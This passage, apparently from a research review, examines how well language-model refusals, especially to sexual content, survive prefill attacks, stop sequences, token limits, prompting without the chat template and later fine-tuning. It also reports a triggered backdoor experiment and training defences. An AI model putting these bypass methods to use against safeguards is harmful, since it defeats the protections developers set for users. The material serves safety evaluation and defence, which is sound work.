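The totals do allow one firmer conclusion. The category breakdown in *RoguePrompt* (2026) puts 50 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests under sexual content. The largest Qwen3-2507 Instruct model, with 235 billion parameters, gave harmful help on 1.0% of the 313 without a prefill, which is three requests. With all kinds of prefill, it did so on 95.5%, or 299 requests, leaving 14 failures. Even if every one of those 14 was a sexual request, prefilling succeeded on at least 36 of the 50:

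$$\frac{50-14}{50} = 72\%$$

At most three of the 50 (6%) could have succeeded without a prefill. So prefills must have defeated this model's refusals on most of the sexual requests, at least for someone willing to make 115 attempts.

The best single kind of prefill failed on 55 of the 313 requests, which could include all 50 sexual ones, so the same calculation gives no minimum number of sexual requests on which it worked. It gives no minimum for Qwen3-Next Thinking either, because every kind of prefill failed on 64 of that model's requests.

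The 50 requests come from StrongREJECT, a set of requests its designers considered malicious, so success on them may be weak evidence of success with a love scene between adults. One of the two graders also gave high scores only to detailed guidance that was likely to work, a standard better suited to recipes than to stories. A StrongREJECT grading prompt reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calls for ratings of how convincing and how specific a reply is. That fits fiction somewhat better, but a vivid story that left out the explicit passages could still score well on both.

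Results can depend heavily on the choice of requests. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help on 83% of the weapons-heavy set after 115 ordinary tries, but on only 22% of StrongREJECT. Its totals with prefills were much closer, at 99% and 90%, which is some reason to expect prefills to work across subjects. Without prefills, however, the rate for sexual requests could be quite different from the rate for weapons requests.

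Tests of other attacks do report results by category, and they disagree about sexual content. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested seven models that are now old. Requests for adult content succeeded 80% of the time at baseline and 57% on average under attack, while the success rate for terrorist content rose from 7% to 17%. An attack can't raise the success rate much when a model already answers most requests, and rewording a request can make the reply worse.

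More recent results differ on whether attacks succeed less often for sexual content than for other categories. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tested image-based attacks on GPT-4o and found similar success rates across categories, except for a lower rate of 62% for sexual content. The paper suggests that an additional filter for that category may be responsible. In *RoguePrompt*'s attack, sexual content had the highest success rate of any category, at 90%.

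*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 24 requests in each of eleven categories. Attacks raised the overall rate of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%, with the largest increases for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Weapons requests also dominate FAR.AI's main test, so if prefills follow the same pattern, FAR.AI's headline figures would overstate how much prefills increase unsafe replies to sexual requests. This comparison is only suggestive, because the benchmark's attacks were all made through the user's message, while a prefill is placed in the model's reply.

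Together, these studies give no good reason to assume that sexual refusals are much easier or harder to defeat than others. The difficulty probably depends on how firmly a model refuses sexual requests to begin with, which varies widely between companies.

### Closed models

Callers can prefill a closed model's response only if the provider's interface allows it, and some providers no longer do. There is therefore less evidence about closed models, and most of it concerns older ones. *Sockpuppeting*, by the security company TrendAI, tested 11 models from four providers. The interface protected three of them, and success rates on the others ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

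These rates are far below FAR.AI's, but the gap doesn't show that closed models refuse more robustly. FAR.AI chose the best of many kinds of prefill and allowed several tries per request. Providers can also run filters around closed models, which may partly explain the low success rates.

A model might also notice that somebody else wrote the start of its reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters, because a model that rejects a harmful prefill might be reacting to the harm and not to the tampering. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings, then prefilled about 25 words arguing for the opposite choice and let the model continue.

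Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best models at detecting prefills. When asked, it identified 9% to 35% of the opposing prefills as foreign across this method and two others, which altered the model's reasoning or an earlier turn of the conversation. It never identified its own text as foreign.

The model often followed a prefill even when it noticed it. When the researchers prefilled the answer directly, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged the text as foreign but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without flagging the prefill. Across all the models, the ability to detect prefills barely correlated with the tendency to resist them ($r = 0.08$).

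A mismatch in writing style seemed to affect mainly whether a model flagged the text, while a mismatch with its preferences seemed to affect mainly whether it went back to its own answer. If refusals behave like preferences, a model would be most likely to recover from a prefill when the request conflicts strongly with what it has learned to do. It would then be more likely to recover when asked for help with a weapon than when asked for erotica, which many models decline less consistently. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test refusals in this experiment, and a safety rule may affect a model's behaviour more or less strongly than a preference about video games does.

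## What does a stop sequence change?

Because a stop sequence doesn't change the model's probabilities, its only direct effect is on how much of a reply the caller receives. Let $\text{cut}(y)$ be the part of a full reply $y$ that comes before the first match of the stop string. The chance that the caller receives a particular text $z$ is

$$P(\text{received } z \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{cut}(y) = z} P(y \mid x)$$

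A stop sequence only cuts off the reply where a chosen string appears, so replies that differ only after that point look the same to the caller. It can't make a model answer, but if a model answers and then adds a refusal or warning, the cut can remove that addition and leave the answer.

This is a deduction from how the software works. Few controlled studies have examined how stop sequences affect refusal, and none of the research discussed below compared a model's refusals with and without a stop sequence.

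### An invented example

Suppose a model writes 100 replies to the same request. It refuses at once in 60, answers and then adds a refusal in 30, and answers without refusing in 10. Someone reading the full replies would call 10 of them fully compliant. If a stop sequence cuts off the 30 mixed replies where the refusal begins, 40 look fully compliant, though the model wrote the requested material in the same 40 replies either way.

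The cut can't extract an answer from the 60 immediate refusals, because they contain none. A real stop string might match those too, and the caller would then receive 60 empty replies. A grader that counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success could then report a 100% success rate.

Researchers could measure this effect without running the model again by saving the full replies, truncating copies of them and grading both sets.

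Conversations with several turns are an exception to the rule that a stop sequence leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Chat software usually sends earlier replies back to the model with each new message. If a stop sequence cut the refusal from one of those replies, the model conditions its next reply on a history in which it simply complied. That might make another refusal less likely, though this too is a deduction.

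### Combining a stop sequence with a prefill

Suppose a caller prefills all 100 replies with the start of an answer. Of the 40 replies that the model began that way itself, three quarters ended with a refusal. If the model continues the prefilled replies the same way, 75 of them would also end with a refusal.

| Caller uses | Replies containing an answer | Replies that look fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
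| Neither | 40 | 10 |
| Stop sequence only | 40 | 40 |
| Prefill only | 100 | 25 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Testing the prefill and stop sequence together would show apparent compliance rising from 10 to 100. The number of replies containing an answer would rise by only 60, entirely because of the prefill.

The example assumes that every late refusal comes after a complete answer. If the model refused soon after the prefill, the caller would have little more than the prefill itself.

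Tests that use a prefill can be hard to check from saved transcripts. MemberJunction notes that the text its software returns doesn't include the prefill. If a test also uses a stop sequence, the transcript may lack both the prefill and the words the model used to take back the answer.

### How often do refusals come late?

Thirty late refusals in 100 replies is probably far too many for ordinary requests. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method for keeping refusals stable when a model generates text with a lot of randomness. The method detects refusals by their opening words, and it missed them on 715 prompts. Two language models labelled the missed replies and found that only 31 (4.3%) began by complying and later declined explicitly. The share among all refusals must be lower, since the method detected many that opened in the usual way.

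Some of those 31 replies gave the user nothing useful before declining. In the paper's example, the model offers to help with creative writing but won't produce fake reviews. The paper also mentions two replies in which the model supplied part of what the user wanted before declining.

Late disclaimers can be much more common. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to write arguments containing rhetorical fallacies. When the prompt let Claude choose the fallacy, 75.5% of its replies were "soft refusals", which complied but added a substantial disclaimer. The disclaimer almost always came immediately after the fallacy, so a stop sequence that cut it off would make many of those replies look like plain compliance.

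Neither study tested erotica. A model that finished a love scene and then added a note about its content rules would follow the same pattern, but how often models do this is unknown. The reasoning models that wrote harmful text before refusing in their final answers also refused too late to withhold it.

### Graders disagree about mixed replies

A stop sequence's effect on the reported refusal rate depends on how the grader treats an answer followed by a refusal. The rubric in *Refuse without Refusal* counts any reply containing a refusal or disclaimer as a refusal, even if the model also gives the information. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule and counts a model as complying if it expresses concern but supplies the requested content.

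Graders that search for stock phrases differ in which part of the reply they search. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of cybersecurity requests, counts a match anywhere in the reply. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of attempts to make a model reveal a password, checks for most of its phrases only at the start. The table shows the results of applying each rule to the 100 invented replies, assuming that the refusals use phrases on the graders' lists.

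| What the grader counts as a refusal | Refusals in full replies | Refusals after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Any refusal or disclaimer (*Refuse without Refusal*) | 90 | 60 |
| A stock phrase anywhere (*Defensive Refusal Bias*) | 90 | 60 |
| Mostly stock phrases at the start (*Gandalf the Red*) | 60 | 60 |
| Failure to supply the content (*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*) | 60 | 60 |

For an attack success rate, the last rule makes the most sense, because the caller can read an answer whether or not a refusal follows it. A stop sequence doesn't affect the result under that rule. The stricter rules are better for measuring whether the model refused at any point, but only if the grader receives complete replies.

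Searches for refusal phrases make mistakes even on complete replies. The search in *Defensive Refusal Bias* matched the majority judgment of human annotators 80.0% of the time and counted more refusals than they did. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) has a typical list, which includes "Sorry", "I can't" and "As an", all of which can appear in an ordinary answer.

Searching for refusal phrases would probably be even less accurate on fiction. If a character in a love scene says "I can't", the search records a refusal even though the model wrote the scene. The search would also miss cases where the model left the explicit part out of a story without saying so, because the reply may not contain a refusal phrase.

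People don't always agree on how to label partial help either. When three researchers in the study by Joad and colleagues labelled replies to 450 prompts, they disagreed about some replies in which the model stated a limitation before helping with part of the task.

### Short output limits

A token limit can hide a late refusal, as a stop sequence can. If the limit cut off the 30 mixed replies after the answer but before the refusal, 40 of the 100 replies would again look fully compliant.

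A very short limit can cause the opposite mistake. Some of the DeepSeek replies Lai collected opened with a promise to keep things respectful, then described intimate contact. A grader that saw only the first sentence might have recorded a refusal. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the model tends to put its reservations first or last.

Reasoning models can also use up the token limit before they show an answer. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's chat documentation, states that the limit covers both hidden reasoning tokens and visible ones. The resulting empty reply is neither a refusal nor compliance, and a careful study would report it separately.

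Output length has a different effect in diffusion language models, which can fill in a reply's tokens in any order instead of from left to right. *A2D* (2025) attacked several safety-trained versions of one such model at different output lengths. One version was less safe at 64 tokens than at 128 or 256. Another was less safe at 256 tokens than the model without the added safety training. The chosen length can affect the whole reply in these models, so the differences may not come from truncation.

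### The end-of-turn token

The end-of-turn token also ends a reply, but the model assigns it a probability at every position, as it does every other token. These probabilities sum to 1, so a change in the end-of-turn token's probability changes the others too.

In a harmless example from OpenAI's documentation, a model has just written "Hello!". The next word is "How" with a probability of about 99.99%, while the end-of-turn token has a probability of about 1 in 57,000. The model goes on to offer help. If it had produced the end-of-turn token instead, the whole reply would have been "Hello!".

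*Derailing Non-Answers via Logit Suppression at Output Subspace Boundaries* (Dam, Knochelmann and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that interfered with this token in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and also made another change, which had a larger effect. Together, the two changes reduced non-answers to politically sensitive questions in most tests but increased refusals or evasive replies in some.

Developers can also train a model to produce the token as a refusal, as *A2D* does with diffusion language models. The model can then decline without writing an apology or explanation, so a search for refusal phrases would miss this kind of refusal.

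Some safety methods accidentally interfere with the end-of-turn token. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that push a model towards refusing while it writes. These methods can concentrate so much probability on a few refusal words that the model rarely produces its end-of-turn token and keeps repeating the same refusal, sometimes in response to harmless requests.

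### Cutting a refusal short on purpose

Shen and colleagues added a form of early stopping to keep refusals readable. Their software searches the most recent part of the output for phrases that signal a refusal. When it finds one, it limits the model to at most 128 more tokens and makes the output more likely to stop at the end of a sentence. The user sees one complete refusal instead of a page of repetitions.

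Shen and colleagues say that the stop sequence doesn't change how often the model refuses. This is plausible, because the software acts only after a refusal has appeared. For the same reason, it can't remove anything the model wrote earlier. In their example, the shortened reply still begins by agreeing to a harmful request before declining.

The software is supposed to stay inactive on harmless requests. If it switched on during fiction, it could misclassify a line of dialogue as a refusal and end the story early.

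### How interfaces report a refusal

Anthropic and OpenAI use different codes to report why a reply ended:

| Why the reply ended | Anthropic | OpenAI's chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| The model finished | "end_turn" | "stop" |
| A stop sequence matched | "stop_sequence", plus the matching string | "stop" |
| The reply reached the token limit | "max_tokens" | "length" |
| The provider's safety system intervened | "refusal", plus the policy category | "content_filter" |

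A researcher checking whether a stop sequence had shortened saved replies from OpenAI would also need a record of the original requests.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* confirms that refusals the model writes itself arrive as ordinary text, so a count based on the "refusal" code would miss them. OpenAI provides a separate field for the model's refusal messages, but it's unclear from the field's description whether every such refusal goes there.

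Anthropic's classifiers can also stop a reply partway through, after the caller has received some of the text. If a researcher saved that text but not the code marking the refusal, the blocked reply would look like a truncated answer. Anthropic warns that monitoring only error rates will miss these refusals, because the interface returns them as successful responses.

### Do reasoning models accept stop sequences?

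Only some models support stop sequences. OpenAI's documentation says that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini don't. It doesn't list newer exceptions, but developers on the company's forum have reported several. *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* describes an error from GPT-5.4 when a user set a stop sequence, which had worked with GPT-4o. *Stop sequence doesn't work with gpt-5.1-chat-latest* describes the same error, although the preceding chat model had accepted the setting. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have changed the interface since. Anthropic's documentation uses stop sequences in an example with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model.

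A stop sequence may cause problems if it matches text in a model's hidden reasoning. In *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, a user reports that an early reasoning model returned an error with one stop string but worked with another that it was unlikely to write while reasoning. This suggests that the software also checked the hidden reasoning for matches, where a match could end the reply before the visible answer began. This is weak evidence about current systems, because it comes from one informal test of a model that OpenAI has since retired.

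Blocking stop sequences would do little to prevent callers from hiding refusals that come late in a reply, because a caller who receives the complete reply can delete the end of it.

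## Do refusals survive when the chat format is left out?

In completion-style prompting, the caller leaves out the chat template and gives the model a text to continue. This changes what the model reads before it replies, whereas prefills and stop sequences act on the reply itself. The method applies mainly to open-weight models, whose users choose the format themselves.

### Why the format could matter

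Safety fine-tuning mostly uses conversations laid out in the chat template, so its loss has no term for a bare document. Training can still change how the model continues a document as a side effect, because the model uses the same parameters for all text, but only experiments can show how large that effect is. If it is large, the model will be about as cautious with documents as it is in conversation, and if it is small, the model will continue them much as its base model would.

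*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific reason to expect some loss of refusals. A chat template puts the same few tokens between every request and its reply. Leong and colleagues found that various safety-tuned models rely too heavily on information gathered at those tokens when deciding whether a request is safe, a weakness they call template-anchored safety alignment. This fits the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a classifier could detect harm best at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. If a model normally assesses requests at those tokens, omitting them may disrupt the assessment. This last point is an inference, since Leong and colleagues were explaining why jailbreaks work rather than what happens without a template.

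Refusals also fit less naturally into a document than into a conversation, where an apology is a plausible reply to a question. Halfway through a short story, an apology would be a very unlikely next sentence, because authors hardly ever stop partway through a published story to say they won't continue.

### Why fiction is a special case

Many sexual requests are for fiction, which suits completion-style prompting unusually well because a story is already a document that the model can continue. If a novelist supplies half a love scene, the most likely continuation is the rest of the scene. A factual request has to be rewritten as a document first.

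The chat format does not affect what a developer permits. OpenAI's usual restriction on erotica would apply to continuing an explicit chapter, however the user presented the text, because a continuation, unlike proofreading, adds new material.

### Llama 2 with and without its chat format

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, made an early comparison using Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, so the results are dated. They gave the model harmful requests in "chat mode", with the special tokens that mark a user's instruction, and in "text mode", without them. In each mode they tried a minimal layout and the layout of the Alpaca training set. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

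| Format | DirectHarm4 (400 requests) | AdvBench (520 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Text mode, minimal | 11.75 | 0.19 |
| Text mode, Alpaca layout | 16.25 | 0.19 |
| Chat mode, minimal | 2.75 | 0.19 |
| Chat mode, Alpaca layout | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Chat mode, with a safety instruction | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the minimal layout, the model gave fully harmful answers to 11 of the DirectHarm4 requests in chat mode and 47 in text mode. That gap is too large to put down to chance. (The last DirectHarm4 figure is less certain, as other tables in the same paper give 0.75.)

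On AdvBench the format made almost no difference, because the model refused nearly everything either way. DirectHarm4 consists of four categories of request that had often succeeded against fine-tuned models, so it probably contains more requests that the model refuses only weakly. If so, the format matters most for those requests. Erotica about adults may well be among them, since many models refuse it inconsistently.

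Most of the safety training seems to have carried over to text mode. Rates of 12% to 16% are far below the 68.6% that Qi and colleagues measured for the base model, although they used different requests.

The difference between the modes grew when the researchers fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems. After training in the minimal text layout, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 40.1% in text mode and 7.8% in chat mode. After training in the minimal chat layout, the rates were 34.1% and 11.0%. A developer who tested either version only in chat mode would have missed most of the loss of safety.

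### Removing the template piece by piece

The September 2026 study *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* offers newer evidence, although its models are small. It mainly studies distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, but it also tested the small models before distillation. The table shows how often requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded in those tests as the researchers removed parts of the template.

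| Format | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Start and end tokens removed | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| Speaker labels removed | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

All three models were safest with the full template. Llama became steadily less safe as more of the template was removed, and its rate of unsafe responses nearly tripled when only the request was left. Gemma became less safe by about three percentage points. Qwen was least safe when only its speaker labels were missing, and was safer with the whole template removed. A partly broken template may confuse a model more than plain text does, though the study didn't test this explanation.

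The study concludes that no single component explains the extra loss of safety caused by distillation. The components' effects are just as inconsistent across the undistilled models, where removing the start and end tokens accounts for all of Qwen's loss but less than a fifth of Llama's.

Dropping the chat template had smaller effects on the second set of requests, SORRY-Bench. It raised the success rate from 26.7% to 35.2% for Llama, from 16.0% to 19.9% for Gemma and from 36.3% to 44.9% for Qwen.

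These rates may understate how much refusal weakened. A model without its usual format sometimes rambles or repeats the question, and a grader looking for harmful content would count such a reply as a failed attack even though the model hadn't refused. Llama 2 also solved fewer mathematics problems in text mode (15.3%) than in chat mode (20.3%), and the same drop in ability may have made some harmful answers fail.

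A developer who tests a model only in the chat format could overlook a loss of safety. After the researchers distilled models on harmless instructions without the chat template, the success rate of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench changed by only −1.4 to +3.1 points in the chat format but rose by 12.7 to 21.1 points in plain text. HarmBench showed a similar pattern for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's rate rose by 17.6 points in the chat format and fell slightly in plain text.

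The study suggests that developers who care most about safety should distil without the chat template and then deploy the model with it. This could help a company whose product always applies the template. It would help much less with an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the template out, and most of the damage appeared in that format.

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that departing from the chat template can weaken refusals in a range of models. Adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model on examples of such attacks, largely removed the weakness from one model but lowered its score on a test of conversational ability from 6.28 to 6.02.

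### Base models refuse too

Base models refuse some harmful requests, so refusal doesn't come entirely from safety fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted replies that began with a common refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% on average, and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

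However, they did this in a dialogue format. Qwen 1.5 0.5B received its own chat template, which the base model handled without difficulty. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense in its template, so the researchers altered it slightly. LLaMA 1 7B received plain user and assistant labels. Each prompt therefore indicated that an assistant would speak next.

A commenter on the post reported an informal test of Pythia 12B, an older model whose training data is public. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only speaker labels. When the prompt also included an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by saying that it didn't understand or couldn't help. This suggests that a base model refuses partly because it is predicting what an assistant would say. Another commenter made the same point, writing that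 a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a henchman than from an assistant.

So the 48% figure is a poor guide to how often models refuse completion-style prompts. A base model that declines a request when writing as an assistant might still continue a love scene, because no assistant appears in the scene.

### Does safety fine-tuning create refusal or strengthen it?

Kissane and colleagues also used refusal directions to test whether base and chat models refuse through the same internal mechanism. Adding the chat model's direction to the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and removing it almost eliminated their refusals. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

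The results for LLaMA 1 7B were less clear. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, usually briefly and bluntly, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still made the base model refuse more often. But removing one didn't stop the base model's refusals, and removing a direction taken from the base model didn't stop Vicuna's. Fine-tuning seems to have added something new or changed the refusal mechanism considerably.

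The difference may be due to the date of the training data. LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came later and may have learned from ChatGPT refusals posted online. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility but note that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference by itself. Copied ChatGPT refusals can't be the whole explanation for refusal in base models, because LLaMA 1 refused without any in its training data.

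The newer base models may not be strictly "base" either. Commenters pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's training text to remove unwanted or unsafe material, and that Qwen 2's training text included instruction data and text written by Qwen 1.5 models. Nobody outside Qwen's developer knows whether Qwen 1.5's training was similar. If a developer puts assistant-style examples into pre-training, some of what looks like an inherited tendency to refuse is really the result of early fine-tuning.

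Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the reverse transfer, from base model to tuned model, and found that it mostly failed. In their main example, Llama 3.1 8B, the base model refused 21% of harmful requests, a version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 99%, and the final chat model refused 98%. The next table shows what happened when they changed the chat model's activations using a direction from each version.

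| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Final chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model, while the supervised version's direction had a large one. This suggests that much of the final mechanism formed during supervised fine-tuning. The base model's direction didn't explain its own refusals well either, since removing it lowered its refusal rate only from 21% to 17%.

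Du and colleagues found limited transfer from base to chat in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B as well, the two models in which transfer from chat to base had worked. These findings are compatible, since a base model might contain the mechanism for refusing but rarely activate it. The direction computed from its activations would then mainly reflect the difference in subject between harmful and harmless requests, and a chat model might hardly respond to it. The chat model's direction would be a cleaner refusal signal, and both versions could respond to it.

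The one exception was the supervised version of Llama 3.1, which refused 85% of harmless requests when the base model's direction was added, so some transfer from base models is possible. But removing the same direction had no effect on that version's refusals of harmful requests.

The evidence suggests that pre-training leaves a model with some ability to refuse and some tendency to do so when it is playing an assistant. Fine-tuning makes that tendency far more reliable, and in some models also changes how the model represents refusal. There is reason to expect weaker refusals without the chat format, because the tendency from pre-training depends on an assistant being present in the text, and developers do most of the fine-tuning inside the chat template.

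### What this implies for sexual content

The two studies that tested Llama 2 and the newer small models without their templates do not report results for sexual content separately. Both also used requests rather than passages to continue. Without the template, "write me a love scene" is still an instruction, which a tuned model may recognise and decline. A page of the scene itself contains no instruction, so these results probably understate how much completion-style prompting reduces refusals of fiction.

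A direct test could give a model the same scene as a request in the chat template, as the same request in plain text, and as an opening passage to continue. Any drop in refusals from the first version to the second would be due to the missing template, and any further drop in the third would be due to the missing request. Testing the base model on the same passages would show whether the tuned model had returned to its behaviour before tuning or had kept some restraint, such as ending the scene before it became explicit.

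Graders would have to judge the story itself and decide whether the model is holding back or can't write explicit scenes well. A model has fewer explicit examples to imitate if its developer filtered them out of the pre-training data, as Google's filtering for Gemma 2 may have done. Such a model might continue a love scene tamely or badly even without the chat template, because it learned from so few examples.

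## Can training make refusals hold?

Models usually receive more training after safety fine-tuning. Companies fine-tune finished chat models on their own data, for example to summarise customer calls, and this can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful.

### How later fine-tuning erodes refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, on harmful and harmless data, then measured the percentage of test requests for which each model produced harmful output. They repeated every run with a limit on how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of a reply.

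| Training data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, limited | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – | 1.8 | – |
| 100 harmful requests with answers | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

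After ordinary training on summaries, Llama-2 produced harmful output for about 77 of the 330 requests, up from about 5. Gemma hardly changed after training on any of the harmless datasets, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data. It also depends on the test, since Lyu, Zhao and colleagues found larger losses after training Llama-2 on mathematics, but they used the kinds of requests that fine-tuned models had often answered.

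Training on harmful examples weakens refusals so much because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gives the first word of a harmful answer a very low probability, and training changes low-probability predictions fastest. Qi and colleagues suggest that the early tokens may also matter when the training data is harmless. A model trained on thousands of summaries learns to begin every reply with the requested content, which could make it less likely to open with a refusal.

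A fine-tuned model can also look safe in testing when it isn't. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests but answer those that included a secret trigger. The model then produced harmful output for 7.6% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first tokens of the model's responses reduced the rate with the trigger to 10.9%.

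### Limiting changes to the first tokens

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every token in the training examples. Qi and colleagues' first remedy weakens this push once a token has become much more likely than it was in the original safety-tuned model. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_{\text{safe}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

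where $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the original model, $P_{\text{new}}$ is the model in training and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is at position $t$. If $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the new probability to the original one, the update for each token has the weight

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

compared with ordinary training. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and falls as the token becomes more likely.

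The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is about 0.02 if it is the third token of the reply and 0.89 if it is the thirtieth. So the model can still learn to write a good summary, but it can't easily learn to comply where it used to refuse.

The limit reduced performance only slightly on most tasks. The exception was mathematics on Llama-2, where ordinary training raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and limited training raised it only to 37.4%, keeping about three quarters of the gain.

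Qi and colleagues suggest that a company selling fine-tuning as a service could apply this limit to all its customers' training runs. The limit does not protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can train it with the ordinary loss. It also preserves the original model's weaknesses along with its refusals. If a prefill could make the model comply before fine-tuning, it probably still can afterwards.

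### Training on replies that turn back

Qi and colleagues' second remedy addresses prefills directly. Each training example contains a harmful request, the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The reply is incoherent because it breaks off partway through an instruction to refuse, and ordinary safety fine-tuning includes almost no examples like this.

The training objective combines these examples with ordinary ones:

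$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(s\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first term raises the probability of refusing after a harmful opening. The second discourages the model from changing how it handles normal requests, using harmless instructions $x'$ and the model's own earlier answers $y'$. The researchers used 256 harmful examples and set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Half the time they set $k$ to zero, to train the model to refuse immediately as well, and otherwise chose $k$ at random between 1 and 100.

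They applied this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The next table gives attack success rates on the HEx-PHI requests, in percent.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |

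The improvement under varied sampling settings is evidence that the model learned more than how to recognize text written by someone else. In that attack the model writes the whole reply itself, and random sampling sometimes leads it to comply when it would usually refuse.

The prefilling results are a weaker test than they may seem, because the model trained on openings of up to 100 tokens taken from harmful answers and was tested on shorter openings of the same kind. The training also did little to protect the model from later fine-tuning. The trained model lost somewhat less safety than the original when the new data was harmless, but harmful data still broke its refusals.

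Qi and colleagues found little loss of ability. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five other tests changed by less than 1.5 points. None of the six tests was designed to detect over-refusal.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, later found a much larger loss of helpfulness. They took models trained on the same type of example and gave them 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama-3-8B answered 98% of them before this training and 26% after it. Llama-2-7B fell from 72% to 30%, and Gemma-2-2B from 98% to 40%. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B showed no such loss, but the training had barely made Gemma-2-9B more resistant to attacks. With only 50 prompts the exact percentages are rough, but Llama-3-8B's fall from 49 answers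 to 13 is too large to be due to chance.

### Harmful continuations that remain likely

Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening can still leave the harmful answer as its second choice. Suppose the retrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 97% and the next word of the harmful answer 1%. The loss on the refusal's first word is only $-\log 0.97 \approx 0.03$, so training has almost nothing left to correct, even though the harmful word could still be the second most likely.

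Vega and Singh (2026), in *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, showed that models trained with Qi and colleagues' second remedy still had harmful continuations among their likely next tokens. A user who chose among those tokens, instead of letting the software draw one, could pass over the refusal and keep the harmful answer going. This is mainly a problem for open-weight models, whose users control how the software picks tokens.

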